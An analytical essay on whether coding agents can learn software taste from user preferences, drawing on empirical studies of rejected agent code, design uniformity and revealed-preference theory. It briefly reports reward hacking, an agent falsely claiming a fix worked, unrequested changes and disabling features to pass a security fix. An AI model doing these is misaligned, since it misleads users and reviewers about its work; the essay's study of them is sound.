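# Can AI coding agents learn taste from their users? Preference data, quality judgement and personalisation

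## What taste in software means, and the claim that coding agents lack it

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a codebase, runs commands and works through many steps to fulfil a user's request. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these tools, describes one as a large language model inside a harness, which is software that turns some of the model's text into actions such as opening a file or running a test. Agents now produce a great deal of working software, but the people who asked for it often rewrite it or throw it away for reasons that no test measures. Programmers and designers tend to call what is missing "taste". Some of them think agents could acquire it by learning from what users accept, edit and delete.

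Taste in software covers several different things, and even a very small program can distinguish them. In *Developing Taste in Coding Agents*, a talk that launched his own agent, Command Code, Awais (2025) asked both it and Anthropic's Claude Code to make a command-line tool (a program run by typing its name) that gives the date in ISO format, as in 2025-11-21. Claude Code quickly wrote a minimal program that printed the date. Command Code built a small project in TypeScript, a stricter relative of JavaScript, and used a library called Commander to handle options. It also set up a testing tool, put the date function in a folder called "commands", started the version number at 0.0.1 and added a banner in text characters.

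Both programs tell the date, but Awais wanted only the second. He began typing corrections to Claude Code, telling it to use TypeScript and Commander and to make the version option a lower-case -v instead of Commander's default -V. He forgot to mention pnpm, the tool he prefers for installing packages, and noticed only when he saw that Command Code had used it.

Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, but only Command Code had a file of Awais's preferences from earlier projects. Awais was also judging his own product. The demonstration does not show whether Claude Code would have done as well with the same file, but it gives an unusually concrete list of what a developer can dislike in a program that works.

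### Correct, good, customary and preferred

A program is correct if it does what the request specified, which tests can usually check. But a specification can omit requirements that seem too obvious to write down, and failures to meet them are easy to mistake for bad taste. Willison quotes an account from late 2026 of a failure that anyone could recognise without refined judgement. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, applied the fixes from a security review, and everything stopped working because the model had made the insecure features secure "by turning them off".

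Shared quality covers the judgements about working software on which most competent people agree. Command Code's date tool read its version number from the project's package file instead of repeating the number inside the program. If the number were stored in both places, one copy would be wrong as soon as somebody updated only the other, and few programmers would defend the duplicate. The commands folder is harder to classify. Awais likes it because a second command can sit beside the first and each is easy to test alone, but a programmer who will never add a second command might call the folder clutter. Whether a choice belongs to shared quality is therefore partly a question of fact, which researchers could test by asking competent people separately and measuring how often they agree. An essay from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health draws on Hannah Arendt's reading of Kant to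 make a similar argument, that a judgement which claims validity beyond one person must face a public test and answer to a community of practice.

A convention is a choice that is right because a team or project has adopted it. In *Style Guides and Rules*, an account of how Google governs a codebase of more than two billion lines, Schwartz sorts the company's rules into those that avoid dangers, those that enforce best practice and those that ensure consistency. For rules in the last group, such as the number of spaces in an indent, Schwartz values "the consistency of having one answer rather than the answer itself". Google's guide for the language C++ also forbids exceptions, a way of reporting errors that is widely used elsewhere. An agent that used exceptions in Google's code would produce something that worked and would be respectable at most other companies, but was wrong at Google because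 it broke the company's convention.

Schwartz also gives the norms of a single file precedence over the team's, the team's over the project's, and the project's over those of the whole codebase, so an agent that follows the company's general style can still break the conventions of a particular file. Schwartz treats good and bad as relative to what an organisation values (one may value a small memory footprint, another the use of new language features). If even basic judgements of quality depend on those values, programmers share fewer standards than many of them suppose.

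Personal taste is one person's stable preference between options, either of which experts would accept. One example is starting version numbers at 0.0.1 rather than 1.0.0. Awais gives the example of a function that adds three numbers. By default, an agent writes it to be called as `sum(1, 2, 3)`, but he wants `sum({ a: 1, b: 2, c: 3 })`, and he wants that form for any function with more than two inputs. Both calls return six, but the longer one labels its inputs and the shorter one is quicker to read.

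A choice can move between these categories without changing. While Awais works alone, his choice of pnpm is personal taste. Once ten colleagues' scripts depend on it, it is a convention, and a newcomer who prefers another package manager still has to use it.

Google's standard for code review draws nearly the same lines for human colleagues. Technical facts overrule opinion, the style guide has absolute authority over style, and any style point the guide omits is personal preference. On those points, the reviewer should keep to the style of the existing code or, if there is none, accept the author's. Google treats design as almost never a matter of preference alone. When an agent writes the code, the developer becomes the reviewer, who would normally defer to the author on matters of preference. But there is no human author to defer to, so it is unsurprising that developers still expect the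 say an author would have.

Goedecke's *What is "good taste" in software engineering?* defines taste as the ability to adopt the engineering values that fit the current project. His example is his preference for map and filter, two functions that transform a list or select from it, over the "for loop", which steps through the list item by item. He feels that he is simply right about this, because map and filter are easier to reason about and rule out a class of counting errors. But he grants that loops make performance easier to predict and adapt better to unusual steps like taking two items at a time. He concludes that engineers who prefer loops care about different things and are no less skilled. He sees bad taste as mostly rigidity, in which an engineer takes a ranking of values that one project needed, such as reliability above simplicity, and applies it to a project that doesn't need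 it.

This definition makes taste hard to measure in an agent. Goedecke thinks toy problems cannot reveal taste because they have no real circumstances for the values to fit. His evidence for good taste is success across several different kinds of project, which takes months to show. A developer can approve a change today that causes the project to fail next year.

Visual design has the same layers, but the boundaries between them fall in different places. *What the hell is taste anyway?*, a newsletter essay, puts page-loading targets outside taste because a page either displays its first content in time or does not. Removing the hover highlight from an unclickable element is closer to shared quality, because the highlight misleads people. A company's established colours and spacing are conventions. The essay also recommends avoiding touches that language models put everywhere, such as italics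 in landing-page text, but this advice fits none of these categories well. Italics are fine on one page and become a fault only when thousands of pages have them, so nobody could find the fault by judging pages one at a time.

Kowalski, writing about interface design, calls taste a trained instinct that people commonly mistake for personal preference. Awais's own habits support this view. He wants an agent to reproduce his own choices in code, which is personal taste, but for visual work he has Command Code apply the preferences of his design engineer, whose eye for margins and padding he considers better than his.

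### Where a preference can live in an AI system

Teaching an agent any of this requires a record of what people prefer and a place to store it. The simplest record is a pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two outputs for the same request, such as the two date tools, and chooses the one they prefer.

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. In reinforcement learning, the model tries outputs, each output receives a number called a reward, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The reward for correctness can come from running tests, but no test scores a folder structure or a variable name. For these, developers can train a second model, a reward model, on people's comparisons of outputs. It takes a request and an output and returns a score, and it is trained to score the outputs people preferred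 above the ones they rejected. A cheaper substitute is an automatic judge, a language model that reads two outputs and picks the better one. Reward models and automatic judges can both be wrong, and reinforcement learning tends to favour outputs that they overrate. If a reward model happened to favour long comments, for example, an agent could raise its reward by padding its code with them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns reward in a way the designers did not intend.

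The preferences learned through such a process can be stored in three places. One is the model's weights, where a preference becomes a default for every customer. A model with a stored preference for TypeScript will use it without being asked, even for people who dislike it, and nobody can identify the preference by inspecting the weights.

Adding a separate scoring model doesn't change the agent's weights unless someone trains the agent on its scores. Someone can also use the scores without training, by having the agent write several versions of a program and keeping the one that scores highest. In principle, each team or person could have their own scorer.

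The last place is text. Rule files (often with names like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md) and skills are written instructions that an agent reads before it works. They don't change the agent's weights. A developer can inspect a rule file, correct it and share it with a colleague. A tool can also write this kind of text itself. Command Code compiles a list of preferences from the developer's edits, and in Awais's talk the result was a readable file with a confidence score beside each entry.

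Text can hold only what a person or program has put into words. Moussa (2026), in *LLMs don't have Taste Buds*, doubts that this is enough. In his creative work he keeps what brings him joy, though he can often hardly say why, and he thinks having to justify each step would stop him from making things. He asks how he could encode that sense and whether skill files can be the final answer. *Taste Is Not a Moat* starts from the same difficulty but is more hopeful, and predicts a job of "taste extractor" for people whose main skill is getting their judgement into a system.

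### Four accounts of what is missing

By late 2026, the strongest agents can generally implement and test well-scoped changes on their own. Russo, an engineering lead at the video company HeyGen, writes in *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever* (2026) that he no longer codes by hand and knows nobody who does. He still finds agents bad at recognising when old code needs restructuring instead of another change. People who roughly accept this picture disagree about what causes the remaining problems.

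Awais thinks the agent lacks information about the person it works for. In *Taste-Driven Development* (2026), he describes AI-generated code as "usually correct" but "rarely yours". The model has no access to the choices a developer has settled on over years, such as how to name variables, when to split off a helper function and how to lay out tests, so the developer keeps making the same corrections. Rule files help, but they contain only what somebody remembered to write, and they go out of date. Awais, for example, had switched from one command-line library, Meow, to another, Commander, about two months before his talk. He proposes inferring the rules from every suggestion the developer accepts, rejects or edits.

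Awais sells the remedy he proposes, and his demonstration supports it less firmly than he suggests. He dictated several of his preferences to Claude Code from memory in well under a minute, and a short rule file would have held them. The case for learning from behaviour depends on the preferences he left out, such as using pnpm. He also concedes that his system learns "patterns, not intentions" and will not anticipate architectural decisions that nobody has shown it.

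His diagnosis still implies three predictions. An agent with a record of one developer's past edits should need fewer corrections from that developer than the same agent without the record. The developer's own record should also help more than another developer's would. A more capable model with no record should keep making choices that the developer reverses.

Calçado (2026), in *Every Trick in the Book*, locates the gap in the project rather than the person. He was responding to an online argument about Cindy Sridharan, an engineer who had told Claude to read her favourite programming books and the code of engineers she respects. She reported that it now almost always writes better code than she does. Most replies called the exercise useless on the grounds that the model had already read all of it. Some added that AI beats nearly every programmer anyway, and others that it will always write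 garbage.

Calçado accepts that models have had the books and the patterns for years. But he says that books on good software disagree, and a model that can reproduce every documented way of reaching a database still has to choose one for the application. By his account, agents generally copy the pattern they find in the codebase, and where they find none they usually write the simplest thing that works. Copying is fine unless the pattern is legacy code that the team has been trying to remove for years. A one-line call to fetch a web page is also fine, unless the team already has a hardened tool for this in a module the agent never opened. In that case, the simple call may leave connections hanging or let an attacker trick the server into fetching addresses it should not. Agents also make the opposite mistake, adding too many abstractions to a small problem to meet needs that may never arise.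 O'Mahony (2025) made a related complaint a year earlier in *Building your own CLI Coding Agent with Pydantic-AI*, that commercial agents do not understand the eccentricities of a specific project.

If Calçado is right, better codebase search and better project instructions should remove the need for most corrections, regardless of who is using the agent. Preferences gathered from other people's projects should help much less, because the right answer depends on the context. He does not object to learning from reactions in general. In 2024 he helped build a code-review product that could infer instructions from past review comments and from what engineers accepted or rejected, but it was meant to learn an organisation's habits.

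Calçado's explanation could be tested against Awais's by observing one developer on two projects and two developers on one project. If the developer made the same corrections on both projects, that would support Awais, whereas corrections that depended on the project would support Calçado. The results would probably be mixed, since Awais also wants an agent to behave differently in different web frameworks and imagines teams and whole companies having their own taste.

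A third diagnosis places the problem before the agent writes anything. Palmer argues in *Code you didn't write* that the taste that matters most now is knowing what to ask for, and that AI tools have removed the slowness that used to limit bad taste. (Palmer is vice-president of engineering at Cognition, which makes the agent Devin.) Presumably a poor idea that needed a month of work was often abandoned, and now it can ship the same afternoon. *The rise of Taste*, by a designer who has been coding for thirty years, likewise argues that choosing what to do now matters more than being able to do it. Russo's working day fits this view, since the human effort goes into planning at the start and validation at the end. This is evidence of where people spend their time, but that may not be where the quality comes from.

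If Palmer is right, results from good agents should depend more on who is asking than on which agent they use. Learning from edits to finished code should bring limited gains, since it would polish features that nobody should have requested. This view also applies to the date tool. Awais's request was only eleven words long, and a more detailed one would probably have led either agent to write something like the second program.

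Stronger general models may also close the gap by themselves, without learning anything essential from users. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, comes close to saying so. According to WorkOS's *Key takeaways from Boris Cherny on building Claude Code* (2026), the event presenter's summary of an interview with him, he once enforced a strict rule against classes, a common way of bundling data with the functions that act on it. Colleagues added classes at weekends and he removed them on Mondays. When the model began to write classes too, the business results were fine, even better, and Cherny decided that his rule had only been an opinion. He expects models to close the gap in product judgement too. Hundreds of copies of Claude already search user feedback for ideas, and although most of the ideas were bad in June 2026, he expected most to be good within months.

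The story about classes supports Cherny's position less than it seems to, because the model went against his preference rather than learning it, and no harm followed. He is therefore making two claims, that general training will supply the qualities developers agree on and that many of the remaining preferences are not worth satisfying. The first implies that complaints about quality will fall from one model release to the next without new data about users. The second implies that code which overrides a developer's habits will not cause bugs or extra maintenance later. Cherny qualified his optimism in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, where he called the criticism that agents can still be bad at judgement and taste "totally right" and said that coding was solved for the fairly simple codebases he works on, but not yet for some customers' big, complicated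 ones.

Su (2026), in *“Taste” Will Not Save You*, shares the expectation but distrusts the word "taste". He recalls that two years earlier commentators were calling prompt engineering the lasting profession of the future, but models then improved until skilful prompting hardly mattered. He suspects that many people use "taste" to mean whatever current AI cannot do, so its meaning shifts as AI improves, from writing code to designing a good interface and then to knowing which apps people want. By that definition, agents will always lack taste and no experiment could show otherwise, which is a good reason to keep to narrower definitions.

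Su also argues that if taste means sensing which product the public will love, nearly everyone believes they have it but almost nobody does, and the typical person is probably no better at it than the AI. This claim is about products, and a developer may still be the best authority on how their own functions should look. But training an agent's product sense on the choices of many users would work only if Su is wrong about those users or their mistakes cancel out.

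## What reviewers and users reject in agents' work

All four accounts of what agents lack assume a gap between code that works and code that people want. Several research groups have measured that gap by studying what users and reviewers reject. The gap is large, but it is much less clear how much of it is due to taste.

### Objections in everyday use

The fullest record of ordinary use comes from Entire, an open-source tool that logs developers' sessions with coding agents. Once a developer switches it on, Entire stores a transcript of every session beside the project's code. Each transcript includes the developer's prompts, the agent's replies and every file the agent read or changed. Entire also links the transcripts to the commits (saved changes to the codebase) that came out of the session and marks which lines the agent wrote. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected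 these logs from public projects on GitHub. The second version of the dataset, from September 2026, has almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 prompts from 589 users. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

The researchers measured how much of the agents' code users kept by replaying every edit in order, tagging each line with its origin and comparing the result with what the user committed. Of the agents' code, 59.4% reached a commit. Users deleted 29.8%, and the agents overwrote about 8%, typically after the user had told them to redo something. Users rewrote only the remaining 3% or so by hand. The researchers also checked 100 of the deletions, and in 92 of them the commit contained nothing similar to the deleted code.

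Awais hopes to learn taste from edits, but deletions were about ten times as common. Unlike an edit, a deletion doesn't show what the developer wanted instead. Some of the deleted code was probably meant to be temporary, such as a script for tracking down a bug.

In 41.1% of sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's output in these sessions, against 55.9% in sessions where both sides contributed code. Less scrutiny would produce the same difference, as the researchers point out, so the figures don't show that agents write better code when left alone. Users who never open the files won't notice clumsy functions they might otherwise delete. The definition also widens the difference, because sessions in which users replace more than a few of the agent's lines with their own don't count as vibe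 coding.

Vibe coding did worse on the one measure of quality that did not depend on the user's attention. Semgrep, a program that scans code for known kinds of security weakness, found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits and 0.15 in jointly written ones. A single rule about build settings produced a third of all the findings, so the exact ratio is not very reliable. Still, the difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that users kept more of the vibe-coded code because it was better.

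Users also object in words. In the Claude Code sessions, they pushed back on the agent's work in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3%. A language model still rated 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. So users usually get something acceptable, but they have to steer the agent towards it.

There is no figure for the share of this pushback that concerns style rather than error. The annotation guide for *SWE-chat* sorts pushback into corrections, rejections and failure reports. In failure reports, users say that something is broken, so these are not about taste. Rejections come closest, since they include output that is "unwanted even if functional". Corrections can be almost anything, from pointing out that the agent changed the wrong file to the user changing their mind. Some requests that express taste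 don't count as pushback, because the guide treats "change the button color to blue" as routine progress. Taste could therefore account for only a small share of the pushback, or the 45.7% could leave out many requests that express it.

The published examples mostly show agents making errors. In one, the agent overlooked an available data field. In another, the agent said it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot of it still failing. The example of a rejection is less clearly an error, since the user undid committed work and asked for a completely different approach.

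Pushback was most frequent, at 74%, in debugging version-control records and in building user interfaces. Most of the version-control prompts came from Entire's own project. The high rate for interfaces might reflect taste, which one would expect to matter most there, or it might simply mean that users notice more of the mistakes, because they can see an interface at a glance and the agent often cannot.

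The labels are rough. A small language model assigned them, and on 100 test prompts its labels matched the human verdict 79 times on whether a prompt was pushback, and 67 times when it also had to name the kind of pushback. Baumann and colleagues warn against taking such labels at face value.

They also sorted users by their behaviour over a whole session. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps to one goal and makes precise, technical corrections to how the agent pursues it. Even among vibe-coding sessions, 36.7% fit this type. People who changed their goal midway were much rarer, at 4.6% of vibe-coding sessions and 8.0% of the rest. These figures are weak evidence against Palmer's view that the main difficulty is knowing what to ask for, since the nitpickers seem to have known what they wanted and disliked how the agent did it. But their corrections may have concerned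 bugs, and the labelling instructions favoured "expert nitpicker" in doubtful cases. It is also impossible to tell from a session log whether anyone needed the product the user specified.

The users in *SWE-chat* are early adopters of a new tool, work on public projects and agreed to publish their conversations. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own codebase. Developers who are particular about how an agent works may be more likely to install a tool that records it. But sessions that users abandon without committing anything leave no log, so the dataset misses some of the worst failures.

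In *Wink*, Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) examined a coding agent that thousands of developers at Meta use. They read hundreds of runs that users had marked with a "Dislike" button and found that the agent had departed from the request, got stuck in a loop or misused its tools. They then used a language model to look for the same faults in about 42,800 ordinary runs. The agent had failed to follow instructions in 15.95% of them and made changes that nobody requested in 6.62%.

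None of these categories is about style. The team wanted faults that software could detect and correct during a run, so it may have left out complaints about naming or layout. Unrequested changes overlap with taste, because developers often praise restraint in a colleague. But an agent that edits a file it had no reason to touch has misread its instructions, and a better record of the user's preferences might not help.

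### What maintainers turn down

Users judge an agent's work while it is in progress, whereas the maintainers who decide which changes enter an open-source project judge it when it is supposed to be finished. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is the most direct test of whether passing automated tests is enough for maintainers to accept a patch. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, took the patches from runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects where fixes are checked by automated tests.

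METR recruited four active maintainers from three of those projects, the Python tools scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them which patches came from an AI. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient than a normal one.

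The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally merged (added to their code) for the same problems, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points below their scores from the automated tests, and maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

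Maintainers could reject a patch for failing to solve the problem, breaking other code, or having poor code quality, which included verbose code and departures from the project's standards. All three occurred, so part of the gap comes from code that fails in ways the tests missed. The code quality category combines shared quality with convention, and METR's results do not separate them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker at it than Anthropic's models.

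The maintainers also turned down nearly a third of the human-written baseline patches, which their own projects had once accepted, although they rated these patches on average about 90% of the way to being acceptable. METR takes this as a sign that the last step of acceptance is partly subjective. Other possible reasons are that the patches were old, standards may have changed, and the maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on. Still, one maintainer's refusal is weak evidence that another would have refused the same patch.

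METR does not treat the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. METR also expects that better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems.

GitHub holds many review comments, because contributors propose changes there as pull requests, which maintainers discuss before merging or closing them. Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, used a language model to sort 19,007 review comments on agents' pull requests into twelve themes. The largest theme, at 38.5%, was what the code did and whether its logic was right. Restructuring and removing redundant code made up 14%, documentation 11.4%, and style and formatting 10.3%. Restructuring and style together make up about a quarter of the comments, if both count as taste in the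 broadest sense. Much of that quarter must reflect shared standards of quality or convention rather than individual taste, because few programmers would defend dead code and many projects have a formatting rule.

Comments on style were slightly more common on pull requests that maintainers accepted (10.6%) than on those they rejected (8.9%). Haider and Zimmermann suggest that reviewers spend time on style only when the logic is sound. Complaints about testing, by contrast, were more common on rejected pull requests. A system that learned only from which pull requests maintainers merged would therefore learn little about style, and might even learn to prefer code that draws comments on it.

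Haider and Zimmermann made no comparison with human code, and reviewers have long spent much of their time on matters other than bugs. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a 2009 study by Mäntylä and Lassenius in which most defects reviewers found affected how easy the code was to understand and change, not what it visibly did. A reviewer who asks an agent to rename a variable may be treating it like any other contributor.

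Farrag's data bear on Calçado's claim that agents overlook what a project already has. In one case, an agent documented a function, and a reviewer replied that the "more common pattern" was to use a different one, which already existed in a file the agent had not changed. Farrag wrote a program to find comments like this, which name existing code outside the proposed change. It identified 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests as this kind, but the true share is probably higher because the program missed many.

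The odds of such a comment on an agent's pull request rose by about 35% for every tenfold increase in the number of code files, as expected if contributors lose track of large projects. But the odds rose similarly for human pull requests in the same projects, and Farrag found no robust difference between the two. Many of the agents' pull requests came through the accounts of developers who knew the project well, which may have hidden a difference. Calçado's problem is real, but on this evidence it is a long-standing problem of joining a large project, and agents are not clearly more prone to it than humans.

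Maintainers also repair agents' work before they merge it, though estimates of how often vary widely. According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), Watanabe and colleagues found that most pull requests from Claude Code were merged, but nearly half of those needed human revision first. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 364 merged pull requests from five agents and saw a reviewer's feedback or direct corrections in only 15.4%. Reviewers had visibly stepped in on 29 of 49 pull requests from GitHub's Copilot but on one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. This difference probably has as much to do with where people use the two agents as with how well they code. The repairs commonly dealt with missing tests, build settings and the project's conventions rather than with what the code was for.

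Reviewers rarely cite style when they reject a pull request outright. Peralta and colleagues also read 353 rejected pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7%. Another 31.2% failed for workflow reasons, such as someone else having already made the change. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers 306 rejected bug fixes. Most often the fix was no longer relevant, and 17.3% had been inactive for too long. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), style or formatting was the stated reason for only 3.7% of rejections.

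Stated reasons are an incomplete guide to why maintainers reject agents' work, because the remaining 33.1% of the rejections that Peralta and colleagues read had no visible reason. Some of those maintainers may have disliked the code and seen no point in explaining why to an agent.

Dislike is easier to see where maintainers call a contribution "AI slop". *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests whose title or label described them this way. It found 1,786 in 76 projects, almost all from 2025 and 2026. Of those that maintainers closed without merging, half were closed within about six hours. Maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases. When they did give one, the most common were a breach of the project's AI policy (141 cases), changes that made no sense to the maintainer (122),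 and simply that the contribution looked AI-generated (117). Maintainers criticised the quality of a specific part of the work in only 36 cases.

In the 117 cases, the maintainer had recognised a manner and was tired of it, as with the italics that are harmless on one page and a fault on thousands. But these maintainers had not asked for the code, and in another 82 cases they were reacting to the contributor's profile, such as a new account that had opened many pull requests at once. An agent that learned from "slop" labels would learn in part to look less like an AI, rather than to write better code. Two projects also supplied about 42% of the cases, so the counts reflect the habits of a few people.

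The reviews suggest that reviewers care first about whether the code works, and that much of the rest concerns shared standards of quality and convention. Personal taste is hard to find in them, which may be partly because reviewers on public projects hold it back. Google tells reviewers to leave matters of preference to the author, and similar rules exist elsewhere. A maintainer who follows such a rule will keep quiet about choices that would annoy them in their own code.

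### Pages and programs that look alike

People often complain that AI-produced visual designs all look the same, and Anthropic largely concedes this about its own model. In Anthropic's guide *Prompting for frontend aesthetics*, Rajasekaran (2025) writes that Claude has a strong knowledge of typography, colour theory and design principles but "defaults to safe choices" unless someone encourages it to do otherwise.

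According to Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, Anthropic calls the cause "distributional convergence". A language model tends towards whatever was most common in its training data, which for fonts and colours means safe defaults. Each page can be acceptable, but everyone who makes a vague request gets roughly the same one. If this is right, the model produces generic designs because nothing in a vague request steers it away from the most typical answer, not because it lacks knowledge of good design.

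Anthropic's remedy is a skill, *Frontend Design*, which steers Claude away from generic system fonts, predictable purple gradients and "cookie-cutter components", and towards unexpected pairs of fonts, asymmetric layouts and animations that start as the visitor scrolls. A skill leaves the model's weights unchanged, so any improvement comes from abilities the model already had. The skill also encodes a particular taste. Asymmetry and scrolling effects might suit a music service, one of the uses Anthropic suggests, but would be irritating on a tax form.

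Banning the defaults also tends to create new ones. Claude Design, a design tool that Anthropic released in 2026, works from a long prompt that includes a list of clichés. According to *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, the overused fonts on the list are Inter, Roboto, Arial, system fonts and Fraunces. Fraunces is an ornate typeface that someone might choose to avoid looking generic, so its inclusion suggests that too many generated pages had started to use it. For the site described in the essay, Claude Design chose three distinctive fonts that were not on the list, and these would become overused too if it chose them for enough people.

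Ong found the same uniformity in the technologies that agents choose. Ong analysed 2,430 runs in which various versions of Claude Code built apps, and rewording a requirement left the choice of technology unchanged about 76% of the time. Claude Code's standing instructions name no preferred tools and tell the agent to follow the patterns of the existing code. A new project has no such patterns, so the choice depends on what the model learned in training.

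Some of the preferences were close to absolute. For JavaScript projects, all 86 answers about where to host the app named Vercel as the first choice, and none named Amazon, Microsoft or Google. In all 29 cases where a JavaScript project needed a database library, Claude Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle rather than its older rival, Prisma. In 12 of 20 categories, the most common choice was to write something from scratch instead of using an existing product, which fits Calçado's complaint that agents build what they could have reused.

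Ong's company, Amplifying, sells this kind of measurement to the makers of such tools, who want to hear that agents' defaults determine how well their products do. The study counts agents' choices, not users' complaints about them. Somebody who would have picked Vercel anyway loses nothing, and a beginner with no opinion may be glad of a sensible default. Uniformity mainly hurts people with unusual needs or preferences, and it is hard to tell from these data how many there are.

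Claude Code's typical choices for a web app include TypeScript and pnpm, both of which Awais wanted for his date tool, so at least part of what he presented as his own taste matches what Claude Code already tends to choose. It did not choose TypeScript for a tiny script, perhaps because it judged that the script did not need it. The disagreement may have been more about how much tooling a small program needs than about which tools are good.

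A short written instruction can override these defaults. Ong notes that one line in a rule file is enough to determine which library the agent uses, and cites an engineer at the car marketplace Cars24 who said a well-made file had cut suggestions of the wrong architecture by about 70%. This is one person's estimate, but it is consistent with Calçado's view that much of the missing information is about the project and that somebody could write it down.

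### Whether the gap is closing

If Cherny is right, complaints should fall as general models improve. Nanda and colleagues report that the agent at Meta failed to follow instructions in 18.69% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.19% with the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. Unrequested changes fell from 6.55% to 5.2%, but the agent got stuck in loops more often.

The maintainers' verdicts in METR's study also improved with newer models, but apparently more slowly than the test scores did. The difference was 9.6 percentage points a year, and METR considers it only weak evidence. When METR included only models that were the best available on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference.

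The *SWE-chat* data are harder to interpret. The share of agents' code that reached a commit was 44.3% in the first version of the dataset, from April 2026, and 59.4% in the second. Between the two versions, the number of projects grew from 205 to 707 and the share of sessions from Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%, so Baumann and colleagues were measuring a different group of users with a different mix of agents. Pushback stayed roughly level from January to September.

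The steady rate of pushback may not contradict Cherny, because people hand over more work as agents get better. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. A user who used to ask for a function may now ask for a whole feature and object just as often, so a steady rate of objections per turn could mean either that agents have not improved or that users have raised their demands as agents improved.

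A fixed set of tasks avoids this problem. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. Evaluators decide whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time achieved this in 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

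A rise of that size in 13 months is hard to reconcile with agents having a fixed deficit in producing what people want. Some of the rise must come from agents finishing jobs that they used to leave incomplete or broken, which has nothing to do with taste. Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional in more than half of the projects, and the score does not show whether a client would have complained that a file was missing or that it was ugly.

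## What a developer's choice reveals and what it leaves out

Logs of agents' work show what developers did with the code, such as which lines they kept or deleted. Learning taste from these logs requires inferring what the developers wanted. Economists have argued about that kind of inference since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their choices alone.

### From choices to preferences

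Before Samuelson, economists explained purchases by utility, roughly the satisfaction a person gets from a good, but nobody knew how to measure it. Samuelson wanted to drop utility and define preference by choice, an approach economists call revealed preference theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the simplest version: a person finds X at least as good as Y if they choose X from some set of options that includes Y. If the choices are consistent enough, an economist can turn them into a ranking and, as Beck explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024), use it to predict choices in situations without data. Reward models extend people's comparisons to new outputs in much the same way.

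The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that a choice does not reveal the reasons for it. In a well-known example, a dinner guest can have the last apple in the bowl or nothing, and takes nothing out of politeness. If the bowl also holds an orange, the same guest takes the apple. Someone who saw only these choices would conclude that the guest's preference between the apple and nothing had reversed, but the guest wanted the apple both times and followed the same rule of manners. Sen concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

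A reviewer may approve code out of politeness despite disliking its style. If a model is trained on approvals, that approval becomes evidence in favour of the style.

Revealed preference theory still has defenders. *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'* (Hédoin) discusses a modern school that thinks Sen's arguments do not undermine its position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that economists often have good reason to treat the causes of choice as a black box. A company could similarly argue that if a model predicts which code users will accept, it hardly matters why they accept it.

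That is reasonable while the company only makes predictions, but not once it trains an agent to get more acceptances, because the agent can then get them in any way that works. The agent will learn to write code users like if that is why they accepted the earlier code, but if they accepted it because they were tired of reading, the agent may learn to write code that is tiring to read.

### One behaviour, many goals

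Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this difficulty as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's habits, limits and mistakes. The result is a policy, π = p(R), which specifies what the person would do in every situation. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both p and R from it.

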